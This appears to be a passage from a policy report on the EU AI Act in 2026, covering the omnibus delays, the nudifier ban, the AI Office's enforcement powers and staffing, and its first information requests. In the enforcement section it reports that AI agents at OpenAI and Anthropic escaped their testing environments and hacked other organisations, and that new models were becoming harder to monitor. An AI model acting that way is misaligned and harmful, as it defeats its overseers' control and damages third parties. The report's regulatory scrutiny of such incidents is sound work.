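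| High-risk AI in products under other safety laws | 2 August 2027 | After a Commission decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | No binding duty on companies | Companies must support it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee a set level |
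| Ban on "nudifier" tools | None | None | New ban | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for listed uses is 16 months, but some systems will be exempt for much longer. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can then keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Each postponement lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

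### The nudifier ban and the AI Office's new powers

Parliament's most visible addition was a ban on "nudifier" tools, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over such images from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. In a statement that Gript published in January, McNamara promised to explore a ban because the Act did not mention the practice explicitly. Ireland made the same request in the Council.

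The final ban covers realistic images, video and audio, and extends to child sexual abuse material. It applies to tools made to produce such material, and to general image generators that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards against it. People who use any AI system professionally to create such material also break the law. McNamara called this "an outright ban", which slightly overstates it, because a general image generator with reasonable safeguards stays legal even if someone occasionally gets around them.

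The law also gives the AI Office exclusive authority over many AI systems, in addition to the underlying models. When the same company or corporate group makes both a model and a system built on it, the AI Office supervises both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems supplied by police forces.

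When it supervises these systems, the AI Office can inspect company premises, demand access and impose fines. It can also charge a company a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

The rapporteurs' call for resources remains as a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The requirement does not guarantee any money, but Parliament can quote it in budget negotiations.

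### The civil society objections

Before the trilogue began, 40 organisations asked the EU institutions to reject the whole proposal. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, they objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public properly. They also argued that the delay left people without timely protection from high-risk systems, such as facial recognition or AI in schools.

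A separate group of 35 organisations and researchers complained about who had been consulted. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum to give civil society a formal voice, but the Commission had still not set it up seven months after applications closed. The Commission had instead discussed the omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

The rapporteurs' main reply was that companies could not reasonably comply with rules whose standards did not yet exist. Parliament's press release on the vote quotes McNamara as saying in the final debate that the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". Kokalari, who was more enthusiastic about deregulation, told entrepreneurs and engineers, "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act."

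This is a reasonable answer on the need for some delay, but it does not address the missing impact assessment. An assessment could have compared 16 months with a shorter period, or estimated how many systems would escape the rules in the meantime. McNamara himself had said in January that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". The Commission had left Parliament little time to gather that evidence, because it published the proposal less than nine months before the August deadline.

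The critics got some of what they wanted on safeguards. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement that the Commission had wanted to abolish, but companies no longer have to enter their reasons for calling a system low-risk or the countries where they sell it, and the organisations had opposed both omissions. They had also criticised Parliament's own plan to loosen the rules for a wide range of products, and the final change for machinery was much narrower.

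They had less success with the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. Under the final law, these bodies can no longer use the Act to ask companies for documents kept under it, and must ask the market surveillance authority instead. The European Union added that the authority must respond without undue delay and that the bodies keep their powers under other laws. This will work only if the authority exists and has enough staff, and the April meeting gave little reason to expect that in some countries.

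### McNamara's double role

In the first half of 2026, McNamara co-chaired a group monitoring the AI Act while leading Parliament's work on rewriting it. The announcement of his appointment as rapporteur disclosed both positions, but the two jobs can conflict. Someone monitoring the Act should ask how much of the delay was avoidable and who was responsible, which a rapporteur seeking a majority for that delay has less reason to do. The rapporteur also needs the agreement of the Council, which represents the governments that had failed to appoint their authorities.

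His question about sandboxes in April shows both sides of the problem. At a monitoring meeting, he asked national lawmakers about a deadline that he was then negotiating with their governments. The answers came from countries at very different stages and made him a better-informed negotiator. But a member who only wanted to monitor the Act might have asked why so many countries were going to miss the existing deadline.

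The case for combining the roles is good as far as drafting is concerned. By January 2026 McNamara had spent over a year in the group's hearings, so he knew unusually well why the Act was behind schedule. Parliament's older digital working groups had also relied on rapporteurs, and Benifei was monitoring a law he had negotiated. McNamara also had limited control over the text, since the committees and the plenary voted on it and the other political groups had their own negotiators.

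The overlap is harder to defend when it comes to reporting, because the committees rely on a co-chair's account of the group's closed meetings. Benifei could have given all the group's reports while McNamara was negotiating the omnibus, which would have removed much of the conflict with little disruption. The group reported to committee on 25 February, three weeks after Sioli's appearance, but Parliament's page does not show which co-chair spoke.

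## The AI Office's capacity and the first enforcement, April to December 2026

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which companies had already had to follow for a year. The rules cover every such model released on the EU market since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

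In the first year the AI Office had to rely on cooperation, since a company that refused to answer questions risked no fine. Companies had to notify the Office when they were developing one of the most advanced models. It discussed their safety practices with them in "technical compliance dialogues", as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them. Bertuzzi's (2025) *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* reports that the Commission also counted on a panel of independent scientists to alert it to systemic risks.

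| | Until 1 August 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Companies answer questions voluntarily | The AI Office can demand documents and answers |
| Testing a model | Only if the company agrees | The Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts |
| Safety measures | The Office can suggest changes | The Office can require changes or have a model withdrawn from the market |
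| Fines | None | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office's powers are meant to escalate. The Office normally asks for information first and evaluates a model if the answers are not enough. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of pursuing the case. The Office still regards the dialogues as its "first tool of choice".

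The Commission settled the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), two weeks before its enforcement powers began. Evaluators can get as much access to a model as the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off its logging to keep it from seeing what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

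### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had far-reaching hacking abilities. It gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies and government agencies so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission tried for weeks to get access. By 11 May it had met Anthropic four or five times without success. OpenAI, meanwhile, had agreed to share its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office.

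The Commission had no power to force Anthropic to cooperate until August, and even then it might have had to argue that a model hardly anyone in Europe could use was on the EU market. The White House also opposed wider access. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic may also have wanted only the best outside testers, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while the UK's AI Security Institute had a track record.

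IMCO debated the matter on 6 May, but Anthropic did not attend. Schaefer writes that its officials could not come at short notice. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members from Renew Europe and The Left complained that it had refused. Anna Stürgkh of Renew called for "clear rules" against large cyberattacks on hospitals and banks. Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that existing law could deal with open-source models that might appear within six to twelve months, including from China. Bart Groothuis, also of Renew, thought most of the danger came from outdated software and wanted the Commission to help companies get rid of it. The article quotes neither Benifei nor McNamara.

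Despina Spanou replied for the Commission that the EU already had suitable laws: "We now need to implement it properly and clarify certain aspects." She was referring mainly to the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Sioli added that from August her office could demand access to models and, in extreme cases, restrict their sale. The Commission already wanted access in May, but had no power to demand it then. Spanou also conceded that a planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act could reveal gaps.

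By June, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That month the US government made the company block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restriction shortly before IMCO's next hearing, on 14 July.

Anthropic took part this time, but it sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, whom IMCO had asked for. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Van Sparrentak, a member of the working group, told Politico that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". At the hearing she asked how the company would keep the model out of the wrong hands and prevent its use "for geopolitical gain". Greenberg said that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws,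 and had found over 10,000 flaws in its first month.

Many of the members' complaints were about who gets access, which is a question of company policy, although a technical employee may well be the better witness on software flaws. Sioli told the members that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a "blueprint" for organising access and choosing trusted users.

### How many people enforce the rules

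Members had worried about the AI Office's staffing since 2024, and the published figures were confusing. In June 2026 Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member, that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official's breakdown of 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

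The counts differ mostly because they cover different teams. The totals include teams that promote AI research and innovation and do not police companies. The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" all seem to describe the AI safety unit, which assesses the most advanced models. They may differ because people joined and left, or because some counts include recruits who had not started. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 people for the safety and compliance units, which is probably the most useful number for enforcement. It still overstates the staff working on general-purpose models, since the compliance unit also does other work.

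The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, describes them as a new team about to start work, but Soares notes that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Parliament and the Council decide that budget together, so Parliament has a formal say over enforcement staff that it never had over the code of practice. In November 2025 the AI Office wanted 53 extra staff, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), although the two plans may not cover the same jobs. The omnibus has since also given the Office many AI systems to supervise.

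With all 38 new posts, the AI Office's safety and compliance units would have about 110 people, far fewer than critics want. Voss had called for at least 200 in those two units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Money will not solve the problem quickly if specialists prefer to work elsewhere. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the UK's institute in 2025, and Transformer puts that institute's starting budget at £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems sensible, because the rules on systemic risk are likely to cover so few companies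 that a small unit with the right people could examine each of them properly.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

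Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. Some companies received none because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, on the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), cites an MLex report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those asked.

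In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel that the first requests covered security, including whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. They also covered monitoring and external evaluation, one of the working group's earlier demands.

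In November the Commission followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then the AI Office had been asking questions for more than three months, but the Commission had not announced any proceedings or fines under these powers.

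A formal case would have to overcome lawyers' doubts that the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. That looks like its best argument, because the duty to assess development risks would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release.

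### Complaints that enforcement is too slow

Voss, the most prominent critic in Parliament, said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). His comments were awkward for the Commission because he belongs to the same German party as its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The New York Times reported in September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

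In November three organisations, joined by two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission followed up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They also argued that the EU needs people who can check what companies report about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, because the strictest duties depend largely on those reports.

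Virkkunen answered that enforcement had begun and that the AI Act was adequate for dealing with autonomous agents. Spanou had said much the same about Mythos in May. The answer was more convincing in the autumn because the AI Office could by then compel companies to reply. But it does not address the objection about the staff needed to apply the Act.

The criticism that the AI Office is too slow is harder to judge. Christoph compares the office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. That law's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. If the AI Office opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at about the same pace with a smaller team. Critics would reply that AI models change much faster than social networks.

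### The working group and its co-chairs since May

There is little public record of the working group's activity since the spring. The clearest evidence is the European Parliament's *Order of Business* (2026) for IMCO's meeting of 6 May, which lists a report from the group in the morning. The Mythos debate was a separate item that afternoon, and IMCO, not the working group, held the July hearing. Press accounts of the information requests do not mention the group, though it may have questioned the AI Office about them in private.

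Benifei and McNamara were co-chairs in the spring and still seem to be, since there is no sign that anyone has replaced them. In the autumn, however, they drew attention for positions of their own.

Benifei wants the EU to revive the proposed AI liability directive, whose withdrawal he regretted in April. He argues that fines under the AI Act punish a company without compensating its victims, who may struggle to prove fault when an AI system acted autonomously. The summer's incidents illustrate his point, since fining the developer of an AI agent that breaks into a firm's network does not repair the damage. Van Sparrentak and Voss also want liability rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, told Parliament on 22 October that the Commission had supported the directive but that member states had been very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At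 Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already addressed some of the same issues.

In the same debate, McNamara called for international talks. "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," he said, naming China and adding that the EU must also talk to the United States. Many members supported such cooperation but disagreed about regulation within the EU. Kokalari, who is also in the working group and is McNamara's co-rapporteur on the omnibus, said that the Greens and Benifei's group, the Socialists, were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more rules while European developers fell behind.
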